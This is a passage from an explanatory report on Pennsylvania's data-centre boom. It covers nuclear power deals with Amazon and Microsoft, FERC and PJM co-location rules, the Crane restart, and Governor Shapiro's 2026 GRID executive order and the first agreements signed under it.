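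PJM's proposal included stricter rules for such outages. Equipment would disconnect the data centre if on-site generation failed, and Talen could not install anything that automatically switched the data centre to the other reactor. Using that reactor as a backup would require PJM's permission and, in some conditions, replacement capacity from elsewhere. PPL Electric Utilities, which owns the local lines, supported the change. It warned that, under the existing agreement, a reactor failure could suddenly leave the grid supplying a large load that PPL had not been able to see.

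FERC rejected the proposal 2 to 1 on 1 November 2024. Its rules require plants to use a standard connection agreement unless "specific reliability concerns, novel legal issues or other unique factors" require different terms. Commissioners Mark Christie and Lindsay See found that PJM had not shown such a need, Utility Dive reported. Many of the proposed terms came from general guidance that PJM had issued after its members failed to agree on co-location rules. This suggested that PJM might offer other plants the same terms, which weakened its case that Susquehanna was unique.

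The ruling did not prohibit co-location or decide whether it shifts costs, and the 300 MW already accepted could go ahead. Power Magazine said the decision was based on reliability and cost fairness, but Christie raised those subjects in a separate opinion, where he warned that approval would set a precedent for similar deals.

Willie Phillips, FERC's chairman, dissented. He argued that a "first of its kind" arrangement was the sort of case for which FERC allowed exceptions, and that obstructing data centres endangered national security. He also objected, more practically, that the rejection discarded the new outage protections while leaving the 300 MW in place. He would have approved the request and required regular reports on how the arrangement worked. But Susquehanna was unlikely to remain a special case. On the day of the ruling, a PJM executive told a FERC conference that developers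 had asked PJM to study nearly 8,500 MW of co-located load, almost 18 times what Talen wanted.

On 10 April 2025, FERC declined to change its decision, according to Nuclear News' *FERC denies Talen-Amazon agreement* (2025). Susquehanna Nuclear took FERC to the federal Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit.

### Amazon's contract over the grid

Two months later, Talen Energy (2025) announced a new arrangement with Amazon, under which it would supply up to 1,920 MW through 2042 and reach the full amount by 2032 at the latest. The power can go to the campus beside the plant or to other Amazon sites in Pennsylvania, where Amazon had just announced $20 billion of investment. Talen expected to move the existing campus onto the grid in spring 2026, with PPL delivering the electricity. Shapiro endorsed the contract and promised to review the project's permits as efficiently as possible.

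Talen's announcement gives no price. News reports at the time put Talen's expected revenue at about $18 billion over the life of the contract. If Amazon took all 1,920 MW from the start, the price would average a little over $60 per megawatt-hour. Deliveries will build up over several years, so the average is probably higher.

The new contract covers four times as much power as the request FERC rejected, and about 86% of Talen's share of the plant. FERC had objected to the terms of the connection, so selling over the grid removed the obstacle. It also means Amazon pays for transmission. PPL's president, Christine Martin, said that connecting large customers lowers the transmission part of everyone's bill because they contribute so much. This is true only if their payments exceed the cost of the upgrades they require. In the 2024 case, Constellation argued that other customers bear most of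 the cost of connecting data centres to the grid.

The choice of connection matters much less for the supply of electricity. A data centre using 1,920 MW reduces the power available to other customers by the same amount whether it uses a private line or the grid. Talen and Amazon said they would explore building small reactors and increasing Susquehanna's output, but the contract mostly assigns power that the plant already produces.

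### New rules for co-location

After the Susquehanna ruling, PJM still had no general rules for co-location. In February 2025 FERC ordered it to defend its tariff, the document that sets its rates and terms, or propose changes. On 18 December 2025 FERC found the tariff unreasonable, partly because co-located loads could benefit from the grid without paying for it, according to Wilson, Li and Grostefon (2026), in *FERC Greenlights PJM Co-Located Load Framework in Part*. Under the new rules, whoever arranges transmission for a co-located load will have to choose one of three services:

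1. Network service is the standard full service. An interim version lets a customer start before the necessary grid upgrades are complete, but PJM can interrupt its supply.
2. Firm contract demand reserves a set amount of grid use for at least a year. Customers cannot switch back and forth between firm and non-firm service to take advantage of market conditions.
3. Non-firm contract demand allows a customer to use the grid when there is spare room, and PJM can interrupt it.

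FERC's *Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and Paper Hearing* (2026), issued on 18 June, set many of the terms and sent others back to PJM for revision. PJM had wanted to offer non-firm service only when the co-located plant was offline. FERC required PJM to offer it every day, whenever firm customers do not need the capacity. Customers that use more service than they have reserved will pay penalties, and PJM will end the service agreement of any customer that twice fails to cut its use when ordered.

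Exelon and AEP have largely won the argument that co-located loads should pay for the grid services they rely on. Data centre developers that can limit what they draw from the grid have gained a cheaper alternative to full network service. Under these rules, a company in Amazon's position in 2024 could have kept its direct connection and reserved only the grid power it needed during reactor outages.

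These options may still be years away. PJM proposed to start offering them on 1 June 2029, but FERC told it to justify that date and consider whether the interim and non-firm services could begin sooner.

### Restarting a reactor at Three Mile Island

Three Mile Island had two reactors. Unit 2 partly melted down in March 1979, in the most serious accident at a US commercial nuclear plant, and never ran again. Unit 1 was licensed until 2034, but its owner, now called Constellation Energy, closed it in 2019 because it could not compete with cheaper electricity.

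In September 2024 Constellation announced that it would restart Three Mile Island's Unit 1 as the Crane Clean Energy Center, and that Microsoft would buy its power for 20 years. The plant will feed the public grid, and Microsoft will count the power it buys against the electricity its data centres use on the PJM regional grid. Constellation estimated that the restart of the 835 MW reactor would cost $1.6 billion, or about $1.9 million per megawatt. In 2025 the US Department of Energy agreed to lend $1 billion of that.

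The restart work includes restoring the turbine, generator, main transformer, and cooling and control systems. Constellation also has to hire and train operators and obtain fuel. In the Associated Press article *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026), Todd Allen, a nuclear engineer at the University of Michigan, compared a restart to getting an idle car back on the road and considered the job large but relatively straightforward.

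Crane also needs changes to its licence. Once an owner permanently closes a reactor, it may store the fuel and dismantle the plant but not generate power. Constellation has asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for an exemption and three licence amendments, which would allow Crane to run until 19 April 2034. In September 2026 the NRC finished its environmental review and found that a restart would have no significant impact, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026). The review was one step towards approval and did not grant the exemption or the amendments.

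Constellation originally aimed to restart Crane in 2028, but in 2025 it moved the target to 2027, after PJM agreed to reconnect the plant that year. NRC officials said in July 2026 that Crane was on course to produce power by the middle of 2027, according to The Express' *Concern persists as former Three Mile Island nuclear plant progresses* (2026). Acharya (2026), in *Three Mile Island restart closes in on NRC approval*, gave the company's target less precisely, as before the end of 2027. In September Constellation said it was ahead of schedule.

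The Associated Press reported that, as of October 2026, no commercial reactor was known to have produced electricity again after its owner began decommissioning it, so there is no completed restart to compare that schedule with. The Palisades plant in Michigan was the closest to restarting. Its owner began loading fuel in August 2026 but paused when a fuel assembly tilted out of position.

Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, said owners could restore closed plants if they set the right level of safety and spent enough to reach it, but said this was not happening. Most US reactors date from 1970 to 1990, and their designers planned for the natural disasters of that era. Lyman argued that public money should go towards addressing these risks, as climate change makes extreme weather more frequent and severe.

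### Why a finished reactor could still wait

PJM gave permission for Crane to reconnect to the grid in 2027, but it expected the transmission upgrades needed to carry all of the plant's power to take until 2031. Until they were complete, Crane might have to limit its output to avoid overloading lines.

Constellation looked to Eddystone, another of its plants, near Philadelphia, for a way around the delay. Eddystone's units 3 and 4 can each produce 380 MW from oil or gas. Constellation had planned to close them in 2025, but the US energy secretary ordered them to stay available in case the grid ran short. Together they held 760 MW of capacity interconnection rights, which let a plant count towards the supply that PJM pays to have available at times of high demand.

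On 31 March 2026 Constellation asked FERC to waive the rules so that it could move Eddystone's rights to Crane. FERC agreed on 1 June, as World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026) reports. The two Eddystone units can still generate electricity, including under the emergency orders, but they can no longer sell capacity in PJM's market.

The transferred rights equal 91% of Crane's output, but the grid may not be able to carry that share of Crane's power in 2027, because the plants are in different places and feed different lines. FERC said only that the transfer could "potentially" increase how much Crane delivers before the upgrades and allow it to operate fully before the end of 2030.

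### Whether a restart adds new supply

Crane has produced nothing since 2019, so its output after a restart will add to the grid's current supply, whereas Susquehanna was already running when Amazon signed its contract. Allen argued that restarting a reactor is faster and cheaper than building a large new one. Wilson and colleagues cite estimates that PJM adds only 2,000 to 3,000 MW of supply a year, while data centres add 5,000 to 7,000 MW of demand. Crane would provide between a quarter and two-fifths of a typical year's new supply.

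Crane may not leave other customers with more power. If the contract leads Microsoft to build 835 MW of data centres that it would not otherwise have built in PJM, they could use everything Crane produces. Other customers would gain only if Microsoft had been going to build those data centres anyway, which nobody outside the company can easily tell. With the Eddystone transfer, PJM on paper gains 835 MW of nuclear capacity and loses 760 MW at Eddystone, a net increase of 75 MW. That understates the benefit, because Constellation had intended to close the Eddystone units, but counting both plants in full would be misleading.

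It is fair to call Crane new supply compared with the grid before the restart, but much less clear that it makes up for the growth of data centres. *Constellation pursues hybrid capacity contracts alongside nuclear uprates* (Martucci, 2026) reported that Constellation was also pursuing contracts that combine its existing plants with batteries, additional generation and payments to customers who reduce their use.

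A 20-year contract that starts in 2027 would run until 2047, but Constellation's current requests would let the Crane reactor operate only until 2034. The company plans to seek a licence extension to 2054, without which Crane would have to close again after about seven years.

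## Attracting data centres and deciding which get permits

The state government could do little about the Susquehanna contract or the Crane restart, but it has much more say over tax relief and environmental permits for data centres. Until 2026 it used both mainly to attract developers, but in August 2026 Shapiro began using them to impose conditions.

### Tax relief, faster permits and Amazon

Under Act 25 of 2021, certified data centres pay no state sales tax, normally 6%, on their computer equipment. Servers wear out or become obsolete within several years, so the exemption continues to save operators money after construction. It will cost the state more than $517 million a year by 2030–31, according to the projection in PA Environment Digest's *Gov. Shapiro Releases Full Governor’s Responsible Infrastructure Development Standards (GRID)* (2026).

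In November 2024 Shapiro added the Permit Fast Track, which coordinates state agencies' work on large projects that need several permits. He held the signing ceremony at Project Hazelnut, a planned data centre development in Luzerne County. Malone (2026) reported in *Shapiro’s pivot* that data centres came to make up more than half of the programme’s projects. Fast-tracked projects still had to meet the same environmental laws as any others.

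Amazon announced in June 2025 that it would spend $20 billion on data centres in Pennsylvania, which the state called the largest private investment in its history. Amazon's policy manager Madrid (2025) told a state Senate committee that the first two sites were Salem Township, beside the Susquehanna nuclear plant, and Falls Township in Bucks County, near Philadelphia. Shapiro later visited the Falls Township site to promote faster permitting, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Governor Shapiro and DEP Secretary Shirley Highlight Administration's Work*.

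In July 2025 the Department of Environmental Protection, which issues most of the state permits a data centre needs, approved 76 diesel backup generators in Falls Township.

Residents often learned little about local projects. In nearly half of the municipalities hosting Fast Track data centres, officials or staff had signed nondisclosure agreements with companies, according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *‘Out of the conversation’* (2026).

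### The $92 billion summit

On 15 July 2025 Senator Dave McCormick, a Republican, hosted the Pennsylvania Energy and Innovation Summit at Carnegie Mellon University. President Donald Trump and Shapiro attended. McCormick announced more than $90 billion of investment, and Trump put the total at $92 billion, with $56 billion for energy and $36 billion for data centres.

The total combined very different kinds of spending:

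| Company | Amount | Purpose | How new it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $25 billion | Data centres over two years | New pledge, but for the whole PJM region |
| Blackstone | $25 billion | Data centres and power supply in north-eastern Pennsylvania | New pledge |
| CoreWeave | $6 billion | A data centre in Lancaster | New pledge |
| Energy Capital Partners | $5 billion | A data centre in York County | New pledge |
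| FirstEnergy | $15 billion | Power lines and other grid equipment | Largely a utility's continuing investment |
| Frontier Group | $3.2 billion | A gas plant on a former coal plant's site | New plant |
| Google and Brookfield | $3 billion | Hydropower from two dams | New contract, existing dams |
| Constellation | $2.4 billion | Higher output at the Limerick nuclear plant | Upgrade of an existing plant |

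The organisers also promoted a gas plant of up to 4,500 MW at Homer City, which its developers had announced that April. The sums offered for training and research were far smaller. Anthropic, for example, offered $2 million for cybersecurity education and energy research.

The four data centre pledges in the table add up to $61 billion, but the official figure is $36 billion. The totals match only if one of the two $25 billion pledges counts as energy, presumably Blackstone's, which included power plants. Google could also meet its pledge while building mostly in Ohio or Virginia. The $92 billion is therefore a poor guide to how much new money Pennsylvania could expect.

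McCormick argued that Pennsylvania had the gas, nuclear plants and skilled workers to help the United States stay ahead of China in AI, and that the projects would bring jobs. Protesters objected to the university hosting the event, and environmental groups objected to the reliance on gas.

Thirteen months later, Shapiro said no AI data centre was operating in Pennsylvania, which means CoreWeave's Lancaster site had not opened. Blackstone's pledge had led to a definite project, and QTS, a data centre company Blackstone owns, won Salem Township's approval for its master plan in July 2026. Google's hydropower contract gave the dams a long-term customer but did not by itself add any generating capacity.

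### Why Shapiro changed course

Shapiro's main public argument was about electricity prices. PJM holds capacity auctions to secure enough power for a future year. Power plant owners name a price for being ready to run, and PJM accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough to cover forecast peak demand plus a reserve. Customers pay for this on top of the electricity they use. Because the auctions rely on forecasts, a planned data centre can raise everyone's bills before it opens, even if it is never built.

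The capacity price rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day for 2024/25 to $269.92 the next year and $333.44 for 2027/28 (Morgan Lewis, *Governor Shapiro Issues Executive Order Imposing New Requirements for Data Centers*, 2026). For 2028/29 it was $325, the highest that federal regulators allowed. Even at that price, PJM bought 6,831 MW less than it needed, a shortfall of more than two and a half times Susquehanna's output.

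Governor Shapiro's *Executive Order 2026-05* (2026) cites an estimate by PJM's independent market monitor that data centres were responsible for $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the costs in the last four auctions. That sum covers the whole PJM region, not just Pennsylvania. The order blames the price rise "almost entirely" on data centres, which overstates their share. At the 2024/25 price, the four auctions would have cost about 9% of what they did, so by the monitor's estimate data centres account for roughly half of the increase. Morgan Lewis lists other causes, including plant closures, delays in connecting new plants and stricter rules on how much capacity each plant can count.

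Prices alone do not explain the timing, because the auction that produced the first big jump took place in July 2024, four months before Shapiro launched the Fast Track. Public opinion changed later. By August 2026, 61% of Americans opposed building new data centres, up 12 points in four months, according to a poll reported in WHYY's *Pennsylvania Gov. Shapiro signs wide-ranging executive order reining in data center development* (2026). In May, Shapiro had visited Archbald, a borough facing several proposals, and heard from worried residents. His Republican opponent for governor, Stacy Garrity, was calling for a pause on development.

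Shapiro first tried incentives. In February 2026 he introduced the Governor's Responsible Infrastructure Development (GRID) requirements, and published them in full in May. Developers who met them would qualify for the Fast Track and other state support, and he asked the legislature to make compliance a condition of the tax exemption.

The House passed a bill to do that on 24 June. It also passed bills to require annual reports on energy and water use and to let municipalities pause new applications while they updated their zoning. All three were stuck in the Republican-controlled Senate in August, according to Power Magazine's *Shapiro Sets Binding GRID Requirements in Pennsylvania, Targets Data Center Power Costs* (2026). Shapiro said the Senate's inaction left him no choice but to act alone, and he signed the order on 18 August. He easily beat Garrity in the 3 November election (Couloumbis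 and White, *Josh Shapiro wins second term as Pennsylvania governor*, 2026).

### How many projects were real

The order refers to reports of more than 100 proposed data centres, but DEP had received permit applications for only 20. According to the press release issued the same day, the Pennsylvania Governor's Office's *Governor Shapiro Signs Executive Order Demanding Data Center Developers Comply* (2026), 58 projects had discussed permits with DEP, 15 had applied for at least one, and five had every permit needed for their first phase. Neither document explains the difference between 20 and 15.

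On either count, at least four-fifths of the reported projects had not applied. Shapiro said many developers lacked financing, access to electricity or a technology company to use the building. These projects could still alarm residents and, if utilities included them in their forecasts, raise capacity prices.

### What a developer has to do

The order's permit rules apply to data centres with a peak demand above 25 MW, which includes all but the smallest. They cover applications submitted after 18 August 2026. If a project applied earlier, the rules apply only to any further permits it needs.

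A developer first chooses whether to sign a consent order and agreement, a contract with DEP that makes the GRID requirements legally binding. To sign, it must notify DEP, attend a meeting about the permits and local approvals the project needs, and negotiate its own version of a 33-page template.

| | Developer signs | Developer does not sign |
|---|---|---|
| DEP starts its review | Once the agreement is in place | After all local approvals and any water permits |
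| DEP issues permits | One by one, after all local approvals | Only after reviewing every application |
| State programmes that promise timely decisions | Apply once local approvals are in place | Do not apply |
| Sales tax exemption | Available | Not available to new applicants |

Whether or not they sign, developers need local approval before they can get a state permit. Signing lets DEP study their applications while the township decides, which could save a lot of time because each process can take years. All data centres have lost access to the Permit Fast Track, even those whose developers sign.

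Before Shapiro's order, a developer could get a state permit for earthmoving and start work before the township had approved the project. David Sanko, who heads the state association of township supervisors, said that work already under way can make local officials feel pressured to approve a project (Meyer, 2026, *What Shapiro's new data center order does*). He supported the order and hoped the state would treat other kinds of development the same way.

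The tax rule is broader than the permit rules because it has no 25 MW threshold. The Department of Revenue now accepts new applications for the exemption only with a signed agreement, and it can take back the tax benefit if a company breaks that agreement. Fourteen locations already held certificates when Shapiro signed the order.

The ban on nondisclosure agreements covers only agencies under the governor, and existing agreements remain in force. It does not stop township or county officials from signing new ones, although residents of the Fast Track municipalities had complained about local secrecy. Amazon has since promised to end such agreements, according to *Amazon ends secret data center pacts and pledges $1 billion* (Shilov, 2026).

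### The GRID numbers

Under the template, a developer must build, bring or buy enough new capacity to meet the data centre's peak demand and enough new energy to cover its annual use. The developer must also pay for any grid upgrades the project requires.

From 2027, 10% of the electricity must be "clean firm energy" from Pennsylvania, rising to 14.5% from 2030 and 32% from 2035. A developer that falls short can pay instead. Nuclear power counts towards the share, although WHYY described the rule as a requirement for renewables. Gas can supply the rest of the electricity, which is 68% from 2035.

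On jobs and investment, each project must provide:

- at least 200 construction jobs at prevailing wages
- at least 50 permanent full-time jobs by its fourth year of operation, paying at least 125% of the state's average wage
- at least $1.5 million a year in pay after that
- at least $250 million of new investment.

A large technology company could easily meet these requirements. The minimum investment is just over 1% of Amazon's $20 billion plan. The pay requirement works out to only $30,000 each for 50 workers, so a company paying the required wages could meet it with far fewer people.

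Other terms are more demanding. Backup generators must have strict emissions controls or be replaced by zero-emission equipment such as batteries. Each site needs at least three air monitors whose readings are public. The developer must also hold extra public meetings and offer the municipality and county an agreement on matters such as noise, traffic and money for local priorities.

### Limits and legal doubts

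Shapiro called the GRID requirements legally binding, but they bind only companies that agree to them, and the order does not ban data centres whose developers refuse to sign. Many developers are still likely to sign because delay can cost a data centre company millions of dollars a day, according to PennFuture's *Governor Shapiro's Data Center Executive Order* (2026). Delay puts less pressure on speculators with no customer waiting, but they will also struggle to pay for local approval and a complete set of state applications.

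Shapiro also promised that the state would not approve a project without the local community's approval, but the order gives townships no new power to refuse projects. Pennsylvania law requires municipalities to allow every kind of land use somewhere within their borders, so a developer can challenge a township that excludes data centres altogether. Shapiro complained that a Montgomery County developer was trying to "sue his way" into building data centres.

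Local approval also does little for residents whose officials want the development. In October 2026, Salem Township created a 4,500-acre data centre district. A group representing 194 landowning families hopes to sell the land for $1.4 billion, an average of about $7 million per family, according to Bisnow's *Salem Township Approves 4,500-Acre Data Center District* (2026).

The order has even less force over electricity bills. It directs the governor's special counsel for energy affordability to argue before the Public Utility Commission, which regulates utilities, that data centres should pay the grid costs they cause and lose power before other customers in an emergency. The commission does not have to agree. The order also does not cover infrastructure related to data centres, according to slides by Robinson (2026), one of Shapiro's deputy chiefs of staff.

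Asked whether he had the authority to issue the order, Shapiro answered, "Without question." The rule on local approval has the firmest legal basis, since state law requires agencies to consider local plans and zoning when they review permits. But Bockis, Dixon and Witmer (2026), in *Pennsylvania Data Center Order Makes Consent Agreements Key*, point out that some permit laws set deadlines for DEP to act. If DEP rejected an application because DEP had not been allowed to start its review, the developer could argue that the rejection was unlawful. They also question whether requiring townships to decide before seeing DEP's findings is consistent with the state's constitutional duty to protect the environment.

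The tax condition looks more vulnerable to a legal challenge. The order relies on the Department of Revenue's authority to set forms and procedures for the exemption, and a requirement to buy new power supply is much more than a procedure. Shapiro had earlier asked the legislature to impose the same condition, and a company could cite that request as evidence that he needed the legislature's consent. A company that signs the agreement gives up its right to challenge the contents, so a lawsuit is more likely to come from a company that refuses to sign.

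The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, objected to changing the rules for companies that had already made plans. The objection has some merit for projects that have some of their permits but still need others. However, the order does not affect existing permits, and the template has an addendum for certain projects already under way. The state's building trades unions supported the GRID requirements.

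Supporters of a moratorium wanted Shapiro to go further, as New York did in July 2026 when it temporarily halted certain approvals for data centres of 50 MW or more. A pause would give the state time to write rules that apply to everyone, whereas Shapiro's approach lets construction continue under terms negotiated project by project. Robinson defended this approach, saying the administration did not want to rule out data centres everywhere in a large state with many sparsely populated areas.

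### The first agreements

Malone reported that none of the data centre developers formerly in the Fast Track had signed by late October 2026. On 4 December DEP announced the first four agreements. Three cover Amazon projects in Salem Township, Falls Township and Kline Township, Schuylkill County, and the fourth covers QTS's project in Salem Township. All four sites had local approval.

The signed agreements require clean energy to reach 32% of each site's supply in 2036, a year later than the template does, according to PA Environment Digest's *Shapiro Administration Secures Binding Agreements With Amazon Data Centers* (2026). Amazon's contract for nuclear power from Susquehanna may already cover that share at its Salem site, if power from an existing plant counts.

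The penalty is $25,000 a day for any violation. The template had proposed $25,000 a day for lesser breaches and $25,000 to $100,000 per megawatt per day for breaking the main energy commitments. For a 1,000 MW data centre, breaking those commitments would have cost at least $25 million a day. Buying 1,000 MW of capacity at the latest auction price costs $325,000 a day, 13 times the flat penalty, so breaking the promise would be cheaper than keeping it if the fine were the only consequence. DEP's control over permits and the threat of losing the tax exemption are probably stronger deterrents.

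Some local objections remained after the signing. Two days before the announcement, *DEP Approves 280 Gas-Fired and 3 Diesel Generators at Falls Township* (Mychalejko, 2026) reported that Amazon had won approval for 283 generators there, on top of the 76 from 2025. More than 400 residents had urged DEP to reject the gas generators, according to Food & Water Watch's *400+ PA Residents Tell DEP to Reject Amazon Permit for Gas-Fired Generators*.

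QTS's site and Amazon's Kline Township site must get their power from new sources. Amazon had already contracted for power at its Salem and Falls sites before the order, so for those sites it will instead pay $300 million over five years to help reduce electricity costs for customers of two utilities, PECO and PPL. The utilities together serve roughly three million customers, so an equal split would give each customer about $20 a year. Amazon has 60 days to propose how to use the money.
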